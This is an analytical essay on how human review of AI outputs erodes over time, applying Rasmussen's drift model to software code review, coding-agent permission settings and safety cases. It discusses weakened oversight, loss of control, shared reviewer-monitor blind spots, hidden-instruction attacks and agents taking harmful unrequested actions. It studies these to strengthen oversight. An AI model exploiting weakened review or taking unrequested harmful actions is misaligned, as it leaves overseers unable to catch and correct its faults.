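Cook and Rasmussen called their model "descriptive rather than normative". It is meant to describe how organisations actually move, so observation could show it to be wrong. But most of the existing studies lack a margin measured in advance, a comparison group, and a rival explanation that predicts something different.

A hypothetical chain of 40 pharmacies has already decided to raise the number of prescriptions each pharmacist handles in a day. Head office introduces the new target in 20 pharmacies, chosen at random, and in the other 20 a year later. Every month, researchers slip 20 prescriptions with known faults into each pharmacy's work and record the share that staff catch. They remove any missed prescriptions before they can reach a patient. They start measuring several months before the first change to learn how much the catch rate normally varies.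 After a year, head office restores the old target in the first 20 pharmacies to see whether any decline in the rate is reversible.

Several explanations are possible, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | With the higher target | After the old target returns |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Catch rate falls month after month | Recovers slowly or not at all |
| A simple trade-off between speed and care | Falls at once, then stays level | Recovers at once |
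| Learning | Staff work faster and the catch rate holds | Stays the same |
| Explicit decision | Falls when a manager tells staff to check less | Recovers if the manager withdraws the instruction |

To establish drift, the researchers would have to show that the catch rate keeps falling while the target stays the same, because a simple trade-off also predicts a drop. Drift predicts a continuing fall because people take each successful shortcut as the starting point for the next. The researchers would also have to interview managers and read their instructions to rule out a series of small orders to check less.

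They would learn very little from one pharmacy. If its catch rate fell from 90 to 80 per cent, staff would miss four planted faults in a month instead of two, which could easily happen by chance. Across 20 pharmacies, the same fall would raise the number missed from about 40 to about 80. That would very rarely happen by chance unless the pharmacies tended to have bad months at the same time, which the comparison group would show.

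Such a trial could show that pressure wears away a safeguard, but it would probably be too small to show that this increases harm to patients. Serious harm is rare, partly because other people also check the medicine. Researchers would need to follow many more pharmacies for much longer and record harm the same way at all of them.

They would also have to agree beforehand on what would count against drift. If the catch rate held steady all year under the higher target, supporters could say that professional pride had resisted the pressure. They might be right, but the explanation would be convincing only if they had named professional pride, and found a way to measure it, before the trial began.

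## Stepwise reductions in human review of AI outputs as a case of drift

People who check AI outputs work under much the same conditions as the pharmacists in that hypothetical trial. Nearly everything they read is fine, there is more of it every month, and somebody is waiting for them to finish. Many organisations depend on these reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields and found that 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation.

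### Boundaries and gradients in a review queue

Suppose a software company uses an AI system to write changes to its programs, a hospital uses one to draft leaflets for patients, and a council uses one to decide claims for housing benefit. In each place, a staff member reviews the output before it takes effect. Each part of Rasmussen's diagram has a counterpart in this work.

| Part of the model | Counterpart in review | Example |
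|---|---|---|
| Boundary to economic failure | Review costs more than the AI system saves | Programmers take longer to read the changes than they would have taken to write them |
| Boundary to unacceptable workload | Reviewers cannot get through the queue | A caseworker receives 300 draft decisions a day |
| Safety boundary | Serious faults get past every safeguard, and nobody can undo the harm in time | Patients follow a leaflet that gives ten times the right dose |
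| Perceived boundary | The amount of checking that colleagues regard as enough | A change is acceptable once somebody has approved it, however briefly they looked |
| Cost gradient | Managers want the output sooner | A finished change waits a day for one signature |
| Effort gradient | Careful reading is tiring and seldom turns anything up | The caseworker reads the summary and skips the evidence |
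| Counter-gradient | Somebody presses for more checking | A councillor asks why a family lost its benefit |
| Margin | How much weaker the safeguards could get before serious harm became likely | The leaflet's reader has become careless, but a pharmacist still checks every dose |

The safety margin can change independently of the share of output that people read. A team that reads one change in ten may have more margin than a team that reads every change, if its AI system makes fewer faults and its tests are better. The margin also depends heavily on whether people can undo the harm. A company that stops reviewing spelling loses very little margin, because it can correct a misspelt web page in five minutes. It loses more if it stops reviewing changes that could delete customer records, because it may never recover them.

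The safety margin can also shrink while people still read every output. A reviewer can approve a change after twenty minutes or after twenty seconds, and the record will show the same approval, so an auditor who counted approvals would not detect the difference. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice.

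### From reading everything to reading reports

A team that gradually reduces its review might go through five stages: reading everything, skimming, sampling, leaving most of the work to an AI reviewer, and reading reports afterwards. The cases below come from different companies. They show people taking steps like these for sensible reasons, but they don't show any one company going through all five stages in this order.

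At first, a reviewer reads every line of the AI system's output and works out for herself whether it is right. The system is new, nobody trusts it yet, and it produces little enough that she can keep up.

As the output grows, the reviewer begins to skim. At Salesforce, AI tools helped programmers write code faster, but senior reviewers were switching between several large changes every day and could not analyse them as well. Many teams limit the size of a change for this reason. But according to InfoQ (2026), the software company Rootly concluded that its own small-change rule had become overhead. The rule suited the speed at which people write, and reviewers were having to piece together related decisions from several changes at once. Both difficulties were real, and a reviewer could respond to either by reading less closely.

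The next step is sampling. To reviewers who have skimmed for months without trouble, reading one item in five carefully can seem better than reading all five badly, and they may be right. Individuals also become selective without any sampling plan. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, the software developer Willison (2026) described a "disturbing realization" that two ways of working he had considered distinct were converging in his own work. One was "vibe coding", in which people accept AI-written code without reading it, and the other was the careful use of AI by professionals. Random Chaos' *Willison*, a summary of his post, reports that he no longer reviews every line even for systems in real use, because the AI has become more reliable at routine tasks. That is a good reason if the AI has become more reliable at the specific tasks whose code he has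 stopped reading.

In the fourth stage, an AI reviewer examines everything and people see only what it flags. Rootly built a reviewer that assesses what users would notice if a change contained a bug, and flags changes that alter what the product does. A smaller step in the same direction is to make the final decision depend on automated tests. Google Cloud describes teams spread across time zones whose reviewers approve a change on condition that it passes its tests. This removed delays of 12 hours, and it is hard to object to when a small correction would otherwise have to wait for the only person who could approve it to wake up.

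Finally, people review work that has already taken effect. In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a company explains that its output had nearly doubled and finished changes were waiting for somebody to click a button. An AI reviewer now approves low-risk changes, and a person reviews them all once a week. This keeps more human review than sampling would, but a fault can now be in use for up to a week before anyone looks for it. The arrangement therefore suits only faults that can wait that long to be found.

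Each of these steps is a small change from the one before, and the people taking it have recently seen things go well. The security researcher Johann Rehberger thinks that companies are normalising deviance in this way. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as writing that organisations lower their guard or skip human oversight entirely because "it worked last time". His main worry is attackers who hide instructions in material that an AI system reads. A record without incidents is especially weak evidence of safety against such attacks, since it may mean only that nobody has tried one yet.

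### A drift pathway at an AI developer

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a similar sequence with a more serious outcome. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers looked for ways severe harm could occur, and one pathway they described does not involve scheming.

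The drift begins when teams at an AI developer use AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. The model does these well, so managers give it more freedom and watch it less closely. They then give it work that senior engineers used to do, at first under supervision and later with less and less. Eventually the model writes most of the new software, or carries out large parts of the research that produces the next AI models, and by then the staff no longer understand much of what it has built.

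The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control. To control a system, people have to know what state it is in and be able to step in when it departs from its task. Engineers who have not read their own code for a year may still be able to switch the model off, but they will struggle to tell when they should. This can happen even if the model is aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what its developers want, because an aligned model can still make mistakes. The only ability the model strictly needs for this pathway is acting on its own, which developers are deliberately building.

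The pathway is a risk analysis that the reviewers developed by brainstorming, with only limited contact with DeepMind. They did not report watching any of its teams reduce their oversight. They considered the pathway highly plausible without strong countermeasures, mainly because organisational drift is well documented in industries with decades of experience of serious hazards. Their judgement therefore has the same weaknesses as that evidence and does not add to it. However, the pathway illustrates more clearly than the ferry and jackscrew cases that people's understanding of the work is itself a safeguard.

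### An illustration with three safeguards

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI system writes 1,000 changes to a company's software every month, and 5 of them contain a serious fault. A person reviews every change and catches 80 per cent of these faults. Automatic tests catch 70 per cent of those that remain. The company then uses a staged release, giving each change to a few users before everyone else, and this catches 90 per cent of what is left. If the three safeguards work independently, the number of serious faults that escape all of them each month is:

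- 5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or about one every 33 months.

The company is under pressure to deliver faster, and the catch rate of human review falls to 60, then 40, then 20 per cent over three successive quarters. The last two rows of the table show what could happen next.

| Period | Serious faults made a month | Review catches | Tests catch | Staged release catches | Faults that escape a month | Average time between escapes |
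|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 80% | 70% | 90% | 0.03 | 33 months |
| First quarter | 5 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.06 | 17 months |
| Second quarter | 5 | 40% | 70% | 90% | 0.09 | 11 months |
| Third quarter | 5 | 20% | 70% | 90% | 0.12 | 8 months |
| Later, if the other safeguards weaken | 5 | 20% | 40% | 80% | 0.48 | 2 months |
| Later, if the AI system improves instead | 1.25 | 20% | 70% | 90% | 0.03 | 33 months |

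The escape rate has quadrupled by the third quarter, but the company will probably not have noticed. It should expect 3 × (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.12) = 0.81 escapes over the nine months. If escapes occur at random, the chance of having none is e^(−0.81), or about 44 per cent. Had the reviewers stayed as careful as they were at the start, it would have been 76 per cent. Nine months without a known escape therefore give a manager hardly any reason to think that review is still working, since such a record is only 1.7 times as likely if reviewers have stayed careful as if they have become less so at this rate.

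Suppose this record encourages the people in charge of the other safeguards to cut back too. The testers stop maintaining some of their slower tests, and the release team cuts the trial period from a week to a day. The catch rate of the tests falls to 40 per cent and that of staged release to 80 per cent, so 0.48 faults now escape each month, sixteen times as many as at the start. The weaker review alone would have quadrupled the escapes, as would the weaker tests and shorter trials together. The two effects multiply because the safeguards act one after another. The first escape will probably come within two months, and the company may well blame the testers and the release team because they made the most recent changes, although the decline in review contributed just as much.

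*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations often estimate a risk by multiplying several small failure probabilities and then ignore it. Those probabilities may be mere assertions, sometimes from the component's manufacturer, and they usually assume proper maintenance. The same criticism applies to the figure of 0.03, which was accurate only while people kept reading, testing and releasing as they had when the catch rates were measured. A manager who still quoted it in the third quarter would be wrong by a factor of four.

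### When a cut in review is warranted

In the table's last row, a better AI system makes 1.25 serious faults a month instead of 5. Review catches only 20 per cent of them, but the tests and staged release work as they did at the start, so 0.03 faults escape each month, as before. If the company had set 0.03 as its limit and had evidence for the lower fault rate, this reduction in review would be warranted, and keeping the reviewers at their earlier hours would waste time they could put to better use.

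If the AI system had improved without anyone measuring it, and the reviewers had become less careful, just as few faults would escape, but only by luck. The company would have no better justification for its next cut in human review, and the AI system might not improve again in time.

An outsider can tell a warranted reduction in human review from drift by asking the people who made the cut for evidence. They should have a limit on total risk, covering all the safeguards together, that they wrote down beforehand, and measurements showing that the safeguards, as they actually work after the cut, keep the risk within that limit. If they can only say that the last period went well, or that this cut is no bigger than the previous one, the cut is drift. The limit also has to stay fixed, because if a company resets it after every cut, every cut will comply.

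The most obvious measurement, the number of faults reviewers find, is ambiguous. At the start, reviewers in the example find 4 serious faults a month. That number will fall to 1 if the AI system becomes four times as reliable and they stay careful, but also if the AI system has not changed and their catch rate has dropped to 20 per cent. A manager who wants to cut review could in good faith take the lower count as proof that the AI system has improved. If the tests run after review, their results will show which explanation is right. They should find about one fault every six months if the AI system has improved, and nearly three a month if the reviewers are missing more.

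A limit also helps a company decide how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's. The second may have needed less review because it gave better signs of which answers were doubtful. A manager who knew only the accuracy figures would have given both systems the same amount of review, which would have been wrong for at least one of them.

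The web-hosting company Vercel came fairly close to meeting this test. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how the company stopped requiring a person to approve every change to one of its largest collections of code, which receives more than 400 changes a week. An AI classifier sorts changes by risk. Changes to payments, security, customers' data and the like still need a human reviewer, while low-risk ones, such as a new colour on a page, do not. For the first few weeks the classifier only labelled changes, so that staff could compare its judgement with their own. The company also decided in advance when it would abandon the experiment, for example if people had to reverse more than 5.1 per cent of changes, three times the usual rate.

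None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review had to be reversed. The company calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true reversal rate was at most 0.6 per cent. It also compared these changes with 513 low-risk changes that people had reviewed anyway, two of which were later reversed. The comparison is limited because changes were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and programmers may have requested review for the changes that worried them.

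This is good evidence about ordinary bugs but much weaker evidence about rare and serious faults. Suppose that one unreviewed change in 2,000 could destroy customers' data. The company would have had a 71 per cent chance of finding none among 671 changes, yet at its current rate of about 230 unreviewed changes a week, it would let through about six a year. Most of the protection against such a fault comes from the classifier, which has to recognise that a change could affect customers' data. It labelled 93 per cent of the changes that affected data integrity as high risk and missed the other 7 per cent.

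The stopping rule has the same weakness as Alaska Airlines' 10 per cent limit. It is a multiple of the current rate, so two rounds of cuts could permit nine times the original rate. Still, Phamous and colleagues had a written limit, a measured result and a way to reverse the cuts, while most people in earlier cases of drift had none of these.

### Cuts that companies announce

Several of the largest cuts in human review have been changes that companies planned, tested and described on their websites, so "drift" seems an odd word for them.

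*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a few engineers built a software product without writing any of the code. Codex, the company's AI coding agent, wrote about a million lines in five months. People may review its changes but do not have to, and AI agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo explains that the agents produce far more than people have time to check, and that in those conditions "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

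Mistakes were probably easy to correct in this case, because the product was an early version used by a few hundred of the company's own staff and some outside testers. But ease of correction depends on whether the harm is reversible, not on the volume of output, and Lopopolo sets no limit on the risk. If the company later sold the product to hospitals and kept the same rule, its safety margin could shrink a great deal without any further change to review. The company would have chosen a rule for an experiment and later a new group of customers, without anyone deciding that hospitals should use unreviewed software.

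People using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, previously approved its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would do this by default on most subscription plans. In the company's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests for approval. They caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the automated check caught 89 per cent. If the check blocks the agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

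On those figures the automated check was clearly the better safeguard. However, Anthropic was asking whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and by then many users were approving almost everything. Vercel argued along similar lines that compulsory review had become "theater", since reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment. (A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment.)

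Even when arguments like these are correct, acting on them can complete a drift that nobody chose. In the three-safeguard example, abolishing review at the start would have raised the number of escapes from 0.03 to 0.15 a month, a fivefold increase that few managers would accept. Once the catch rate has fallen to 20 per cent, abolishing review raises the number only from 0.12 to 0.15. A manager can then show, with good data, that review contributes very little. That is true of the last step, but most of the loss happened earlier, when reviewers had too much to read. To avoid this, a company would have to compare the new arrangement with review as it was meant to work, as well as with review in its current state.

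A cut in human review can therefore be drift even if the company announces it. NASA's managers also recorded and signed each of their decisions about the booster seals. But openness makes a cut easier to judge, because outsiders can see what the company compared and under what conditions it would reverse the cut.

### Where the analogy strains

Safety researchers developed the idea of drift by studying equipment that stayed much the same for years. A ferry's bow doors do not become four times more or less reliable overnight, but an AI system can when its developer releases a new version, and the company using it may have no say in the timing. If an update took the fault rate in the example from 1.25 a month back to 5 while review remained at 20 per cent, escapes would rise from 0.03 to 0.12. A cut in review that was warranted before the update could be unsafe after it, even though everyone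 at the company was working as before.

Rasmussen anticipated part of this difficulty. In 1997 he wrote that technology was changing much faster than management structures, with legislation lagging further behind, and that these differences in pace were themselves a problem. With AI, the evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic compared its automated check with a similar one from OpenAI, but noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version the week before, which could change the results. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case listed model updates among the events that should prompt a developer to reassess such a case.

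Margin can also disappear because there is more to read. Suppose the AI system in the example begins to write 3,000 changes a month, with the same proportion of faults, and the company hires no more reviewers. The reviewers work as hard and as carefully as ever, but they can read only a third of the changes. They now catch 27 per cent of the serious faults instead of 80, and escapes rise elevenfold, from 0.03 to 0.33 a month. Rasmussen's gradients may explain why the company did not hire more reviewers, but the reviewers' behaviour did not cause the increase. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem oversight saturation and notes that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails.

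The same study warns that people who oversee AI systems may gradually lose the skill and knowledge they need, which makes a cut harder to reverse. When an airline shortens its greasing interval again, the grease works as well as it did before. But a company that brings back full review after two years may find that its reviewers no longer know the program well enough to spot faults. If they caught 80 per cent of faults before the cuts and only 60 per cent after full review returned, twice as many would escape under the same written procedure.

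The largest difficulty for the arithmetic is that the safeguards may not fail independently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for an AI system that writes code and a second that checks it. The chance that a change contains a fault and the checker misses it is:

- Average chance of a fault × average chance of missing it + covariance of the two.

The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together from one change to the next. It is zero if the checker's weak spots are unrelated to the writer's, and positive if both tend to go wrong on the same changes. The next table gives an invented example in which half of the changes are hard for both.

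| Changes | Chance of a serious fault | Chance that the checker would miss it | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 routine | 0.1% | 5% | 0.025 |
| 500 difficult | 0.9% | 35% | 1.575 |
| All 1,000 | 0.5% on average | 20% on average | 1.6 |

Multiplying the two averages gives an expected 1 missed fault in 1,000 changes, but the checker actually misses 1.6, because most of the faults are in the changes it finds hardest. Ghanem calls the actual figure divided by the expected one, here 1.6, the coincident-failure ratio. A company can estimate this ratio by planting faults unrelated to the AI writer and comparing the checker's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the writer's own faults. In this example, the checker would miss 20 per cent of faults planted evenly across the changes and 32 per cent of the writer's.

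People find the same things difficult too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ghanem expects the problem to be worse when both AI systems descend from the same model or learned from the same public code, because mistakes made by the one that wrote the code are likely to get past the other. He cites two studies from 2026 that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial shared failures. But he acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the effect across writing, defending and testing software together, and he treats the claim that it extends across all three as a hypothesis.

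This matters most at the fourth stage, when an AI reviewer takes over from a person. A company might test the AI reviewer on planted faults, find that it catches 80 per cent, and conclude that it is as good as the human reviewer it replaced. With a ratio of 1.6, about 0.05 faults a month would escape instead of 0.03. Keeping a person in the process may not prevent this, because someone who reads the AI reviewer's verdict before looking at the change no longer judges it independently.

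## What is known about how people review AI outputs over time

A company that wants to know whether its staff still review AI outputs properly can measure three different quantities. Care per item is how closely a reviewer examines an output she looks at. The share reviewed is the proportion of outputs that anybody looks at. The load is the number of outputs for each reviewer. The time people have for reviewing connects them:

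- Review hours per reviewer = outputs per reviewer × share reviewed × hours spent on each reviewed output

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 program changes a month and spends six minutes on each, or ten hours in all. Her colleagues then start using AI and send her 300 a month. Reviewing all of them as carefully would take thirty hours. If she still has only ten, she can spend two minutes on each change, or spend six minutes on each of 100 and let the other 200 through unread. Either way, her reviewing would become less thorough even though her standards hadn't changed, so drift would be easier to recognise if care fell while the load stayed constant.

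The number of faults that get through depends on both the share of changes a reviewer reads and how carefully she reads them. A reviewer who reads a random half of the changes and catches 80 per cent of the serious faults in them catches 40 per cent overall, the same as if she read every change and caught 40 per cent. Company records give a fair idea of reviewers' workload and the share of changes they read, but a much poorer idea of how carefully they read.

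### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has evidence on all three quantities from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, in an email to several hundred engineers and other staff. Productivity was measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that each engineer got merged, or accepted, in a month. The company let the researchers analyse 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

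The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company was labelling about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they first used the tools and about twice as much after nine months, so reviewers became overloaded gradually. AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

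The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so counting pull requests understates how much there was to read. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers examined about 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end.

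These percentages suggest that people were reviewing less. The table applies them to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The results are approximate because the percentages and the volume may not start from the same month.

| What people did | Before | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
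| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave twice as many silent approvals. Most of the additional output therefore received either a silent approval or no human review. Not every silent approval is careless, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many pull requests as closely as before.

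He and colleagues compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others from the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. After the June 2025 email, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Reviewers seem to have given less attention to all code, which points to overload more than to misplaced trust in AI, since we would expect misplaced trust to make them give AI-written code less attention than code written by people. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that their size did not capture.

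Some of the reduction was also deliberate. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review, which helped it keep up with the higher volume. Pull requests that still got a commented human review did not move any faster. One in ten of them took at least 73 hours from the first work on the code to merging, compared with 63 hours before the rise in volume.

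This fits the account of drift fairly well in one respect. The company had a target for merged pull requests, which measured the speedup but not what was happening to review. But the pressure doubled, so this does not show people taking ever larger shortcuts under constant pressure. A simple trade-off between speed and care would produce much the same result.

### What a flat revert rate can show

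As human review declined at He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, but this is weak evidence about quality because merging depends on the same reviewers whose work was changing.

The revert rate is more informative. If people had been catching many ordinary bugs in the pull requests they stopped reviewing, and nothing else had caught those bugs, reverts should have risen. He and colleagues reasonably concluded that there was no sudden drop in quality. The quick reviews may have caught very little, the AI reviewers may have made up for them, or the code may have improved. The revert rate does not show which of these explanations is right, and each would give the company a different reason to cut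 review further.

A fault also appears as a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing the fault. Developers with an AI tool may find it easier to write a repair. He et al. estimated that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones made by AI, and some of the difference may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

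The researchers looked for new faults more directly by checking what developers did in the week after a pull request was merged. Developers whose changes were AI-written were about 5 percentage points more likely than others to open a bug fix in the same codebase. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

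This evidence is of little use for judging rare, serious faults. In the earlier example with three safeguards, the decline in human review quadrupled the serious faults that escaped, from 0.03 to 0.12 in every 1,000 changes. Even if the company reverted every one of them, its revert rate would rise by only 0.009 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. He and colleagues note that their measures also miss incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

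### Evidence from other programmers

Open-source software developers leave public records of their reviews. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI were closed without an explicit review. Among these pull requests, those from contributors who owned little of the existing code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. This is worrying because these contributors probably know the code least well. But the finding compares kinds of work and doesn't show that review declined over time, and these contributors may have been using AI for small jobs that needed little review.

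*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in leading open-source AI projects followed up to June 2026, human review comments per line of code fell as code output increased. Accounts that run fleets of automated agents got far fewer comments per line than other accounts. Comments per line depends on both how carefully people review and how much code there is to review. If reviewers write 100 comments a month while the code grows from 10,000 to 20,000 lines, comments per line will halve even though the reviewers are doing exactly what they did before.

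Reviewers can also hand over part of the reading to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of surveyed developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25 per cent had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This may improve a review by directing a tired reviewer to the difficult part, or it may leave her checking only what the AI system has noticed. The survey also suggests that developers adopt AI reviewers because they have too much to review, but it provides no evidence that AI reviewers solve this problem.

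Some of the evidence comes from staff at AI companies describing their own habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026 that he and his colleagues were rapidly becoming more dependent on the models, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's recollections can't establish how common this is, but they describe a change over a short period at a company whose AI systems write most of its new code.

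### From approving each action to interrupting

Programmers who use an AI agent can also review what it does while it is working. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had told it not to. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's researchers analysed millions of interactions to find out how this changes with experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. An online summary by jc-aiwiki gives a figure of more than 40 per cent for people who had used the agent at least 750 times. But the same summary reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around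 ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

Anthropic's interpretation, reprinted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, is that people exchange one form of supervision for another when they stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. The company also cautioned, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default at the time. So some of the change may be people learning to set up the product as they had always wanted it.

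Some independent evidence suggests that users remain involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that people using Claude Code interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and objected to its response after about 46 per cent of prompts. They objected about as often when they left all of the coding to the agent. Anthropic's later figures also suggest that people choose what to examine. Users approve 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A person who reads the plan closely and then lets the agent carry it out may be using her time sensibly.

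However, more frequent interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. People who manually approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Suppose that people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when approving manually and 21 per cent when approving automatically. If they use automatic approval in 20 per cent of equally long sessions, they will interrupt 5 per cent of turns overall, and if they use it in 40 per cent, they will interrupt 9 per cent. In this invented example, the increase comes entirely from greater use of automatic approval, with no change in how closely people watch in either setting.

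Beginners and experienced users may also be different kinds of people, because those who found they could not trust the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session onward.

For safety, the most important question is which faults each form of supervision can catch. A user watching an agent rewrite the wrong file can stop it if she notices in time, and can usually restore the file afterwards. She cannot interrupt a command that deletes a database in half a second. Replacing approval with interruption therefore reduces the safety margin only slightly for slow, reversible actions, but greatly for fast, irreversible ones. The interruption rate combines both kinds of action.

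The permission settings look more like drift. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking them. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules allowed any code in Python or another programming language, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing any command. A user could easily add such a rule to stop one annoying request, without realising how much else it permitted. The rule stays in place afterwards, when the agent may be working on something more dangerous.

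A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. The users in these sessions had not replaced the permission requests with another safeguard, such as the automated check that Anthropic later made the default, at least not within the permission system.

### Attention during a single session

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments showing that people monitor reliable automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

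The approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove that this happens. If 99 per cent of requests were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent. To measure how carefully people review requests, an experimenter has to include some that they ought to refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 professional testers, who caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. They worked in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. The experimenters changed only the text of the request, so nothing dangerous ran.

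Testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Repeated approval may have worn down their attention, but people who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not say whether the experimenters chose the timing at random. If they did not, the later results may include more people who were careless from the beginning.

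Even taken at face value, the decline explains only a small part of the failure. While still fresh, the testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. If programmers behave the same way at work, restoring their attention to its level at the start of the day would still leave a very weak safeguard.

Paid testers had less at stake than people working on their own systems, who might have noticed a command that threatened their data. But people at work have deadlines and see far fewer dangerous commands, and both could make them less careful. The study is therefore better evidence of how attention can fail than of how often it fails in ordinary work.

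The results also show that a person might add little as a second check. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, compared with 89 per cent for the automated check alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were evidently hard for both the testers and the automated check to recognise, as in Ghanem's account of shared failures.

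Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that were serious enough to damage a live system, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own settings, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment's finding that manual approval gave less protection than its name suggests. Anthropic sells the product and gains when people leave it running for longer, which is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the experiment.

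An experiment lasting one session cannot show drift over months. A reviewer's attention may recover after a night's rest, whereas drift requires quick checks to become normal practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* calls this longer process "calibration debt", a growing gap between how far people rely on an AI system and how far the evidence justifies it. Their reliance grows with satisfactory use, and serious failures are too rare to correct it. The idea is plausible and close to Rasmussen's, but the graph illustrating it is schematic and contains no measurements. Testing it would require planting faults over many months in the work that the same reviewers check, as in the hypothetical trial with pharmacies.

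### A correct answer from the wrong method

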